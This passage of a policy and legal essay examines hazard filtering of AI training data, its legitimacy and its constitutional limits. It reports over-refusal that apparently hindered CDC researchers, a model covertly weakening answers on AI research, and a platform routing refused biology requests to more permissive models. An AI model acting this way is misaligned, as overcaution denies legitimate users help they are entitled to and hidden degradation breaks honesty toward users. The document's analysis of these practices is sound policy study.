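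Defenders of filtering can point out that governments did not need hazard filters to start censoring. China's experience strongly supports this argument, because its measures took effect two years before *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment appeared, and keyword lists are an old technique. Better classifiers might still help a censor remove viewpoints that keywords miss, but nobody has shown that Chinese companies took such classifiers from work on filtering weapons information.

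Pretraining removal is the most expensive method, but the expense deters outsiders much more than it restrains developers or governments that can give them orders. The "very high" cost in Ball and Hackemann's comparison includes retraining a model from scratch. A developer that is about to train a new model anyway pays only for the filter, which added less than 1% to the computation in *Deep Ignorance*. A censor can change a finished model's politics in minutes by editing its system prompt, as happened with Grok, but may also want removal for the same reason biosecurity experts do, because it is harder to undo than refusals.

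O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering works better on precise facts than on attitudes. If so, a censor could more easily use it to keep a model ignorant of a particular massacre than to make the model loyal to a government.

A third reply is that narrow written criteria have held elsewhere. Since 1985, American policy has kept classification as the normal way to restrict fundamental research, and officials did not turn their worries about H5N1 into a general power to censor biology papers. Volokh explains that firm limits can help both sides, because people who would accept a small restriction often oppose it for fear of a larger one, and a limit they trust removes that reason to oppose it. But the American policy binds officials publicly, so scientists and journals can object if they break it, whereas a developer can change its own criteria whenever it likes, and few outsiders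 would know. And Britain's system for blocking child abuse images acquired a new use without any change to the definition of those images.

A filter's design can provide some of the missing restraint on wider removal. A filter that excludes the proteins of viruses that infect humans depends on biological classifications, so it cannot be used to remove newspaper articles. A general classifier that follows written instructions can be applied to other subjects by changing those instructions, so a developer that uses one has more reason to publish them and every change to them.

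Lower cost is the best-supported of the three routes. The British courts reused an existing system, researchers have applied filtering methods to harmless subjects, and a developer would need little extra computation to add another category. The evidence is strongest for a developer extending its own filter to neighbouring subjects, as with papers on AI deception. The evidence is much weaker for political censorship, because governments and owners already have cheaper tools.

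It is plausible that weapons filters make people more willing to accept the removal of other content, but this is almost untested. Researchers could tell half of a survey sample about weapons filters and then ask everyone about removing medical misinformation, extremist writing or criticism of a government. If the informed half accepted more removals, that would be the first direct evidence for the critics' claim. A smaller difference for political criticism than for extremist writing would suggest that people distinguish between the categories.

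The legal route currently has the least evidence for AI, because no court or regulator is known to have extended a rule on weapons data to other content. That could change quickly if a legislature made hazard filtering compulsory. British courts took only three years to go from the first order against Newzbin2 to a trade mark order against sellers of counterfeit watches.

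## Whether private developers may decide what models know

An AI developer can filter its model's training data without anyone else's approval. Even if the filter removed exactly the documents that an ideal panel of experts would choose, people could still object that the company had no right to make that decision.

### What people can ask of whoever decides

A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it even when they would have decided differently. Most people accept court verdicts in this sense, including verdicts they think are wrong. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about power exercised through algorithms, asks whether those who hold such power use it for a good purpose, whether they follow proper procedures, and whether they are the right people to hold it. The case for removal addresses only the purpose. For a body that limits other people's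 access to knowledge, the rest comes down to six tests:

- Authority: the decision is this body's to make, because the public gave it the job or because it is deciding about its own property.
- Competence: it understands both the danger and the science.
- Public reasons: it states its grounds, and people with different politics could accept them.
- Consistency: it treats similar material alike.
- Appeal: someone who loses by a decision can ask for it to be reconsidered.
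- Review: an independent person can examine the whole system and get it changed.

Most companies never face such tests. Nobody expects a publisher, for example, to hear appeals from every author it rejects. The tests matter more as more people depend on a product and have fewer alternatives to it.

### Safeguards designed for a government censor

Evans and colleagues worked out safeguards for a government regulator with the power to censor dual-use research. They first reject three simpler solutions. An absolute right to publish would protect even the most dangerous papers. Telling the regulator to give openness extra weight leaves the weighing to its discretion, so scientists still couldn't predict what it would do. Requiring compelling evidence of danger before any restriction would only postpone that uncertainty. They propose these safeguards instead:

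1. The regulator should be independent of agencies that face short-term electoral pressure, as courts are independent of legislatures.
2. Governments should staff it so that its members have little incentive to exaggerate dangers.
3. The most intrusive measures should have to pass a strict test: a compelling purpose, a narrow restriction and no milder alternative.
4. The review should take account of time and place, which favours temporary secrecy, as in the botulinum case.
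5. The regulator may cite only dangers that all reasonable people recognise, not political inconvenience. In 2003, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change, and this rule would have forbidden it.
6. Restrictions must be feasible, though a partly effective one can be justified if the alternative is a global catastrophe.
7. The most dangerous work could move to a few secure laboratories. Scientists there would lose some public recognition, but could receive better pay, more resources or problems that nobody else can work on.

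The authors leave open how to regulate private research, so applying their safeguards to an AI company extends their argument. The company combines roles that the first two safeguards would separate, because it builds the filter, sells the model and would be blamed for a disaster.

Hazard filtering selects documents by their content, so the strict test in the third safeguard applies. The purpose is compelling, but a blocklist that flags about half of ordinary biology papers isn't narrow. For a closed model, refusals and identity checks may provide much of the same protection while leaving the knowledge available to vetted scientists. If so, removal is not the least restrictive measure. Those alternatives stop working once people can download a model and strip out its refusals, so a precise filter on an open-weight model could pass the test.

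A developer could adopt the fifth safeguard immediately by promising to remove only material that would help someone cause mass death. Companies also have other motives for restricting models. In June 2026, Anthropic defended limits on what its model Claude Fable 5 would do partly by arguing that foreign adversaries should not use it to improve their own AI (Fortune, 2026). Those limits did not involve removing data, but a company could use the same argument to justify a filter. People in any country could accept restrictions meant to prevent a pandemic, but a scientist outside the United States has no obvious reason to accept restrictions meant to protect an American lead in computing.

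### The missing list of hazardous data

Biosecurity experts such as Jassi Pannu complain that developers have no agreed standard to follow. According to Newsmax, Pannu said that no expert-backed framework identifies which biological datasets pose meaningful risks.

Developers draw different boundaries about what to remove, as the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open did. A plant virus could be missing from one model and present in another, although its danger to people is the same.

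Experts could not easily write a definitive list, because they disagree about the risk and can't measure it directly. The microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In the same article, Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand pointed out that nobody can test the danger from end to end without building a bioweapon.

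Official lists have gaps too. Evans and colleagues note that avian influenza was on the US agriculture department's list of dangerous agents but not the health department's. Horsepox was also missing from the health department's list, although critics thought its synthesis provided a guide to making smallpox. By 2010 the NSABB and others had objected to regulating dual-use research by listing pathogens. A useful standard would have to describe kinds of data rather than pathogens, as the tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues do.

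Developers can be partly excused for lacking the competence to decide what to remove, since there is no list for them to follow. They should still tell the public which boundary they chose and who advised them.

### Two cases of developers judging scientists' work

In two recent cases, Anthropic's restrictions affected working scientists through refusals and closed accounts. Neither case involved removing data from a model's training set, so they are evidence about how a developer judges dual-use science, not about the effects of filtering.

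The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are better documented. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work could help vaccine developers, and the application described the scientists as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

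Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". The company chose caution because missing a real weapons programme could be disastrous. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether it judged them fairly.

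The other cases show how hard it is for a classifier to be consistent. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. Two further projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unhindered because the classifier screens for help with known weapons, and the scientists were designing new molecules.

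Anthropic closed the accounts in those last two cases because the users had evaded its rules about where people may use Claude. A company clearly has the authority to enforce its terms of service, so these bans are easier to defend than a ban based on the science alone. But they don't settle whether the research was acceptable, because they weren't based on the research.

In the second case, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web wrote that Claude "blocked" them. The harm depends on what the researchers needed and how quickly they could get it elsewhere, but few users have a stronger claim to information about a virus than disease-control staff during an outbreak.

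If a model wrongly refuses to help an agency's researchers, the developer can fix this quickly by verifying the agency and lifting the refusals for its staff. If the developer had instead removed the relevant virology before training, it would have to supply the missing papers or train the model further, and the researchers might not notice what was missing.

Anthropic had more information in these cases than a filter has. It could see the requests and, in some cases, the institution and the attempts at concealment, but it still couldn't establish the purpose. A filter avoids that problem because it screens documents without accusing anyone, but it withholds the material from everybody, including the CDC.

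### The developers' side

Developers can reply that they are responsible for what they release. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the public would not excuse its maker for waiting for an official list. Developers also act where the law often doesn't. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the blocks in the September cases as voluntary, with no legal guardrails behind them. The US congressman Greg Casar complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. His complaint is a reason to want public rules and for companies to act on their own until those rules exist.

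Developers can also argue that they may choose what to build. No law or moral rule obliges a company to make a virology assistant, just as no publisher has to print a virology textbook. This argument is strong against anyone who claims a right to a particular product. It is weaker when the company sells a model as a general source of knowledge, because customers then rely on the model without knowing that the company chose to leave some knowledge out. The legal argument that choosing training data is protected speech is a separate matter.

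A government might also make worse decisions, and the hantavirus outbreak is evidence of that too. Two people had died by 26 April 2026. In May, Warnock (2026), a US senator, cited reports that political appointees were muzzling the CDC and asked the health secretary to let its experts speak. According to HealthDay's *Trump Admin Bars Key U.S. Researchers From Global Virus Response Talk* (2026), the government had also barred officials at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from communicating with the World Health Organization. It later let them attend virtual meetings, but only in small groups and only to listen. These restrictions stopped scientists from talking to each other during an outbreak, which interferes with science more directly than a refusal by Claude does.

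The government has also restricted models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the letter it received "did not provide specific details". Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that the company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration lifted the restrictions some weeks later.

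These examples come from one administration, and citizens can vote a government out or challenge it in court. They also don't show that companies decide well. The government's conduct was objectionable because it gave few reasons and silenced people with relevant knowledge, and a company can do the same. Anthropic's standard for the government is also a good one for developers. A developer that removes virology from a model without publishing its criteria would fail at least the first part of that standard.

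### Whether users can switch

If users can easily move to another model, a developer's filter limits only its own product. Switching is harder in a market dominated by a handful of companies than in one with hundreds, but the number of companies matters less than whether their models have the same gaps. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each remove one in ten papers from a field. If they choose independently, the probability that all five models lack a given paper is:

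(1/10)^5 = 1/100,000

If all five use the same filter, the probability is 1/10. A scientist could then try every model on the market and gain nothing.

Developers' choices about what to remove probably overlap in part. They have no common list, so their models have different gaps, but they share tools and sources. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's experiment, for example, both relied on material from WMDP. An agreed list would make filtering more competent and consistent, but scientists would find it harder to escape a mistake by switching to another developer's model. They would therefore have a greater need for appeals.

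The chikungunya case shows that users can get around one model's refusals by switching to another. The applicants were using a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists. Its developer added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic says that after it banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models.

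The platform could do this because its developer knew which requests Claude would refuse. A user who gets a fluent but incomplete answer from a filtered model sees no refusal to indicate that something is missing. Some people can't switch even when they know about a gap, for instance because their hospital or government laboratory has approved only one model.

Easy switching between models also weakens the safety case for filtering, because misusers can switch as easily as scientists. A developer can't claim both that its filter keeps dangerous knowledge from misusers and that scientists can easily get the same knowledge from a rival. Open-weight models make switching even easier, though they are less capable than the best closed ones.

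### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tried

No measure developers have tried so far establishes independent control over a hazard filter, but several come close to establishing partial control.

| Remedy | Test it would help to meet | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Competence | The NSABB's advice on papers; two outside experts read Anthropic's September report before release |
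| Published criteria | Public reasons and consistency | O'Brien and colleagues described their filter and published a sample of its terms |
| Outside audit | Review | Specialist firms test models for dangerous biological abilities |
| Public consultation | Authority | Public criticism led Anthropic to change hidden limits on Fable 5 |
| Researchers' appeals | Appeal | Three developers give vetted users wider access |

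According to Volz, the two experts who read Anthropic's report, former US assistant secretary of defense Andrew Weber and former CDC director Susan Monarez, found the cases alarming. Their involvement gives the findings some credibility, but commenting on a report gives experts much less power than being able to reverse a ban. A panel for training data would need access to the filter and members from the neighbouring sciences, appointed by someone other than the developer. Otherwise it would lack independence, as Evans and colleagues thought the NSABB did.

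An industry body could host such a panel. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers the risk that general AI systems will operate specialised biological software. It draws on experts from inside and outside the forum's member companies, and outlines how industry, government and the biosecurity community might coordinate. The same group could draft a common list of hazardous data. The forum could provide expertise, but independence would be harder to provide because its members are AI developers.

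The easiest remedy would be for developers to publish their criteria. A developer could describe the categories it removes, the threshold for removal and its reasons without naming individual papers, which would avoid directing misusers to the most dangerous ones. Publication alone doesn't make criteria fair. China's standard sets out its political risks in detail, but that doesn't make them acceptable grounds for removal. Criteria also have to meet the fifth safeguard.

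Outside firms such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio already test models for dangerous biological capabilities, according to The Irish Times, and developers use the results to decide on safeguards. An audit of a filter would also have to measure the harmless science it removes, because a firm that looks only for danger would have no reason to report that a model had become useless for gene therapy.

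Nobody is known to have consulted the public about a hazard filter, but public pressure can influence developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 openly sent users to a less powerful model when they asked about some subjects in biology or cybersecurity, but it deliberately weakened its answers on some AI research without telling them. Anthropic estimated that the hidden weakening would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company quickly changed its approach after critics objected.

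The critics knew about the limits only because Anthropic had described them in the model's system card, the document that reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic could also change the limits without training a new model. A protest after release would come too late to change a model trained with a hazard filter, so a developer would need to consult people before training begins.

The most developed remedy is vetted access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run programmes that give approved users more capable or less restricted models. Anthropic concludes from its toxin cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material.

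Such access programmes help a virologist at a large company more than one at a small university, who may have no protocols to show. In the *Science* proposal on pathogen data, researchers asked governments to ensure that biosecurity rules don't exclude scientists from poorer institutions or countries, and a company's access programme could easily exclude them. Such a programme can also return the decision about access to the state. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for US-based organisations that the federal government had approved, according to Newsday (2026).

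Vetted access lets approved people use what a model has learned, so it is useless if the model never learned the subject and the developer has kept no other copy of the material for them. An appeal against the filter, by contrast, would let scientists argue that it had wrongly removed part of their field and get a decision before the next training run. Appeals about whole categories would be more practical than appeals about single papers, because authors rarely know whether a filter removed their work.

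A company can withdraw any of these remedies when they become inconvenient, unless a law requires them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A law on filter oversight with similar thresholds would cover the general models that most people use. It would probably miss the makers of most biological sequence models, who remove whole groups of viruses but have much smaller budgets.

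## Whether governments may require filtering

Developers filter training data by choice, and a law on oversight would leave that choice with them. A government could instead order them to remove a subject from the data. China already requires companies to screen training data for political content, but no country is known to have ordered the removal of hazardous science.

Suppose the US Congress required developers to remove certain virology papers from a general-purpose model's training data before releasing the model in the United States. The law would cover every paper on a federal agency's list and any other document that describes the same methods. Journals could still publish the papers, and anyone could still read them.

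The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. It doesn't bind private companies, so a developer that chooses to filter doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights, even if critics are right to call it censorship. It does bind Congress, so a court reviewing a law that required filtering would ask whether the law restricts speech, whether it does so because of content, how strictly to examine it, and whether it is narrow enough to be upheld.

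### Whether choosing training data or releasing a model is speech

A developer's best argument about its own rights is that choosing training data is a kind of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed. Volokh (2024) compares the selection of training data to a publisher's editorial direction in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*. FIRE, a free-speech group, makes the same claim for training data, fine-tuning and filters in its essay *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*.

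The comparison is weaker for a developer that gathers trillions of tokens from a web archive, because it has probably never decided whether to include any particular virology paper. A developer that deliberately added a collection of biology papers would have a better claim. The majority in *Moody* also recalled that a company can't object to carrying other people's speech unless it is expressing something itself.

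A second argument relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of individual doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing. The state argued that it was regulating conduct, and in a similar case an appeals court had treated such data as a commodity, like beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck the law down by 6 to 3 and observed that creating and sharing information is speech. The argument is that training data is also information, so restricting it restricts speech. But Vermont had singled out drug companies and their message to doctors, and a training program doesn't share the documents it processes with any person.

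In the 1990s, courts considered whether the First Amendment protects publishing encryption software, and releasing a model raises the same question. The government required a licence to export such software and counted posting the code online as an export. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling stands. The judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

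This reasoning applies poorly to a model's parameters. A programmer can learn a method by reading source code, but nobody can learn virology by reading the billions of numbers in a model. Researchers do share and study parameters, so a court might still protect their release as part of scientific communication. No court is known to have decided this question.

### Whether a model's output is speech

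A challenger could instead argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output, since the law is meant to change what models can tell their users. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh lean toward this view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They accept that a program has no constitutional rights, but think its creators may have them. They put more weight on the rights of users, who listen to what the model produces and use it to create their own speech.

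The law professor Peter Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text, because the developer doesn't know what the model will write and the user only asks the question. He is concerned about safety laws, which can't work without limiting what models produce. He would place AI output in categories that the First Amendment protects less strongly.

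Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. According to Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that no human speaker knows what a model will say when it produces its output, while David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models don't intend to communicate. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts look at the facts, including how much of the training data people wrote and whether an answer can be traced to a human source. He thinks current chatbots still have the necessary human link. An answer that restates a virologist's published method would have a stronger link than most.

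The disagreement is about whether speech is protected only when the speaker has rights. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the best precedent for the view that speech can be protected even when the speaker has none. A federal law made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The foreign governments that sent the material had no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent because having to ask officials for the mail burdened the addressee's rights.

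In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) bases his case for protecting AI output on the right to receive information. Using an example from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, he argues that readers lose as much when a government censors a political novel written by an algorithm as when it censors one by Tolstoy. Bassini also distinguishes coverage from protection. A court can accept that the First Amendment covers AI output and still uphold a restriction on some of it.

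The user's right to receive information is a stronger basis for challenging a virology filter than the developer's right, because it doesn't depend on anyone having edited the training data. The user's claim is still weaker than Lamont's, because his mail already existed and somebody had sent it, whereas a user of a filtered model wants answers that the model never learned to give. A right to receive information has never included a right to make somebody produce it. The user's claim would therefore depend on the law having stopped a developer who wanted to train the model on virology.

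### The *Garcia* ruling and the cases since

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced one of the first rulings on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. A mother sued the maker of an app for chatting with fictional characters after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech.

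Conway thought the company had listed similarities to video games and social media without explaining why they mattered. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett accepted that a platform makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position. She was less sure that a platform does so when it tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and lets the model decide what qualifies.

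Critics attacked the ruling at once. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged the judge to allow an immediate appeal because early decisions about a new technology tend to influence later ones. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a think-tank paper, calls her reasoning contrary to law and logic. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It does not bind other judges, and Conway left open the possibility of deciding differently with more evidence.

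Rulings in 2026 have addressed related questions but not this one. In June, a California judge refused to overturn a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a minor. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), the judge distinguished liability for a platform's content from liability for its design, and found that *Moody* had not addressed design. Congress could call a filtering requirement a design rule, but a virology filter is defined by content, and the jury was supposed to consider features that caused harm regardless of content.

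A second case concerns training data directly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged, partly on First Amendment grounds, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to block the law while the case continues, although he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win. xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), and outside groups were filing briefs with the Ninth Circuit in July. Describing data is a much lighter burden than removing it, so a win for California would not show that Congress could order removal.

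### Whether the law depends on content

If a filtering law restricts speech, the restriction is almost certainly content-based, meaning that officials have to look at what a text is about to know whether the law applies. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law that distinguishes between subjects is content-based even if its motive is harmless. A law that requires filtering a list of virology papers plainly distinguishes between subjects.

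The government could reply that it is regulating a dangerous capability rather than anyone's message. It made a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal law prohibited material support for foreign terrorist organisations, including training and expert advice, and American activists wanted to teach two such groups to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court accepted that the law was mostly about conduct, but treated it as a restriction on content in this case because whether the plaintiffs broke it depended on what they said.

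The virology law would at least be viewpoint-neutral. It would remove a listed paper whether its authors supported or opposed gain-of-function research, and courts are most hostile to laws that favour one side of a debate. Congress could avoid the content problem with a rule that applies regardless of subject matter, such as a limit on the size of any model that a company releases for download. That limit would burden chemists, novelists and programmers, even though its purpose would be to keep virology from a few people.

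### Which test applies

A court's answers so far determine how much the government has to prove.

| What the court thinks the law restricts | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct only | Rational basis: Congress had a plausible reason | Upheld |
| What software does, as in *Junger* | Intermediate scrutiny: an important interest, and not much more burden on speech than it requires | Probably upheld if the list is short and the evidence of danger is good |
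| Speech, because of its content | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of serving it | Probably struck down for closed models; uncertain for open-weight ones |

These predictions are informed guesses, since no court has applied any of the tests to such a law. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. *Humanitarian Law Project* is the main reason to think a filtering law might. The Court demanded more of the government in that case than intermediate scrutiny would, but it also deferred to officials' judgement about national security. It upheld the law at issue 6 to 3 without requiring proof that the activists' lessons would lead to violence.

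The case is a poor match for hazard filtering in one important respect, because the activists planned to work directly with organisations the government had named as terrorist. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently, and said it was not suggesting that Congress could restrict such speech even if terrorists benefited from it. A model that explains virology to millions of students, doctors and scientists looks much more like independent speech than a lesson for a terrorist group.

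### When the government may stop publication in advance

The law would also apply before a developer released anything, so a challenger could call it a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume such orders are invalid. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which a judge stopped the publication of technical information. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government argued that combining public facts can be dangerous even if each fact is harmless alone. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide,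 but he found that it could help a country build the weapon sooner and issued a temporary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication would be a worse mistake than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom, because it might contribute to nuclear war.

Defenders of filtering make the same argument about irreversible mistakes, and they also worry about a tool that combines scattered public facts. But the case is weak precedent. One trial judge issued a preliminary order under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the start. Before the appeals court ruled, other publications printed similar material, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No comparable statute covers virology, and every paper on the hypothetical list would already be in print.

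The law could also face a procedural objection. In *Bernstein*, the panel objected to encryption licences partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to get a court's decision. An agency that could add any paper to the list without giving reasons would invite the same objection. Congress could reduce the risk by defining the methods itself, setting deadlines for the agency, and letting both developers and the papers' authors challenge a listing in court.

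### Whether the law is narrow enough

Preventing an epidemic is a compelling purpose by any standard, so the decisive dispute would be about means.

The law would have trouble being both narrow and effective. If it covered only the listed papers, developers could remove exactly those papers, but their models would learn the same methods from reviews, theses and later papers. The government would then have to explain why a measure with such large gaps justifies any burden on speech. If the law also covered every document that conveys the methods, developers would need a classifier, which would remove a great deal of text that Congress has no reason to suppress. Even the milder filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed nearly 4 million documents from their main training text.

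A challenger would also point out that the virology law would leave the papers in libraries and search engines. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not restricted other violent media, which raised doubts about its purpose. The government would have to answer that a model helps a misuser more than a library does. That is plausible, but the Court held in *Brown* that a state restricting speech bears the risk of uncertain evidence, and the evidence for filtering comes mainly from small models.

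Congress has alternatives to requiring filtering. It has already made it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction intending that someone use them in a violent federal crime. In one extreme case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the family of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals. Congress could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or require refusals and identity checks on hosted models. Any of these measures would leave virologists free to use a model trained on their field's research.

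Refusals and identity checks don't protect an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, so the government could argue that nothing milder than filtering works for these models. But releasing parameters to everyone most resembles publication, so a court that protects such releases at all may protect them strongly. A law with a good chance of surviving a court challenge would probably cover only very capable open-weight models and a short list of specific methods, and would let vetted scientists obtain an unfiltered version.

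### Pressure that stops short of a law

Governments have easier ways to get data filtered than a direct order, and the constitutional rules differ for each.

The government can decide what its funding pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. An agency could therefore probably require filtering in a model built with its grant, but not in the recipient's other models. Such a condition would depart from the American policy of leaving fundamental research open, though the Constitution does not require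 that policy.

A health agency may choose to buy a model with virology removed, just as it may buy a textbook that omits the subject. The 2025 order on ideological bias also applies to government purchases. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that officials may not end a contract to punish the contractor's speech on public matters. An agency that refused to buy a company's filtered model because the company also sold an unfiltered one would come closer to that kind of punishment. Even a lawful purchasing condition may affect what other customers can buy, since a developer may not want to train a separate model for one customer.

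Export controls could come closest to a general ban. Anyone who posts an open-weight model online makes it available abroad, so requiring a licence to export models that contain hazardous virology would in effect require a licence to release them. Opponents of the encryption rules made the same objection. American export regulations generally exempt published information, which protects virology papers, but it is less clear whether the exemption would protect a model trained on them. Limits on foreign customers' access to a hosted model, like those the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic in June 2026, leave American users unaffected and would be easier to defend.

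Lawsuits can also push developers to remove dual-use science from their models. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* treats a court's award of damages as government action, and predicts that developers facing broad liability will restrict useful information first. It cites a 1991 case in which two people needed liver transplants after picking mushrooms that an encyclopedia had wrongly described as safe. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. OpenAI now faces suits in Florida over a mass shooting at a university. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that a victim's widow alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting and denies that the First Amendment protects the company's conduct. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's reply that a chatbot's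 maker is not liable when criminals use factual information. A victory for the plaintiffs could lead developers to remove weapons knowledge even if no legislature has voted to require it.

A voluntary accord raises no constitutional problem if the companies are really free to refuse. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The National Rifle Association had alleged that New York's chief financial regulator pressed insurers to drop it after a school shooting and offered to overlook other violations if they did. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, any threat of consequences, and how the company understood the message.

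An older case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), involved something closer to an official list of hazardous papers. A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the distributors withdrew them, and the Court found the system unconstitutional. An agency could publish a list of hazardous virology as expert advice. Its legal position would be much weaker if it also decided which developers got export licences and told them it was monitoring them.

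Proving government coercion is hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by people who claimed that federal officials had made social media companies remove their posts. The plaintiffs had not shown that pressure from officials, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them harm. If a developer removed a virologist's papers from a model after meeting with White House officials, the virologist would have the same problem, and would first have to discover that the papers were missing.

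### European and international law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to receive and impart information without interference by public authority. Its second paragraph allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for listed aims, including national security, public safety and health. Judges therefore weigh the restriction against its purpose without first choosing a level of scrutiny. Bassini contrasts this balancing of rights with American distrust of any government control over speech. He finds that European courts have hardly considered whether an algorithm's output is speech, although the European Court of Human Rights has long applied Article 10 to companies.

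Article 10's explicit right to receive information helps someone challenging a filtering requirement. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to show a Soviet television programme it could pick up from a satellite. The court held that Article 10 protects the means of receiving information as well as its content, and a language model is arguably such a means.

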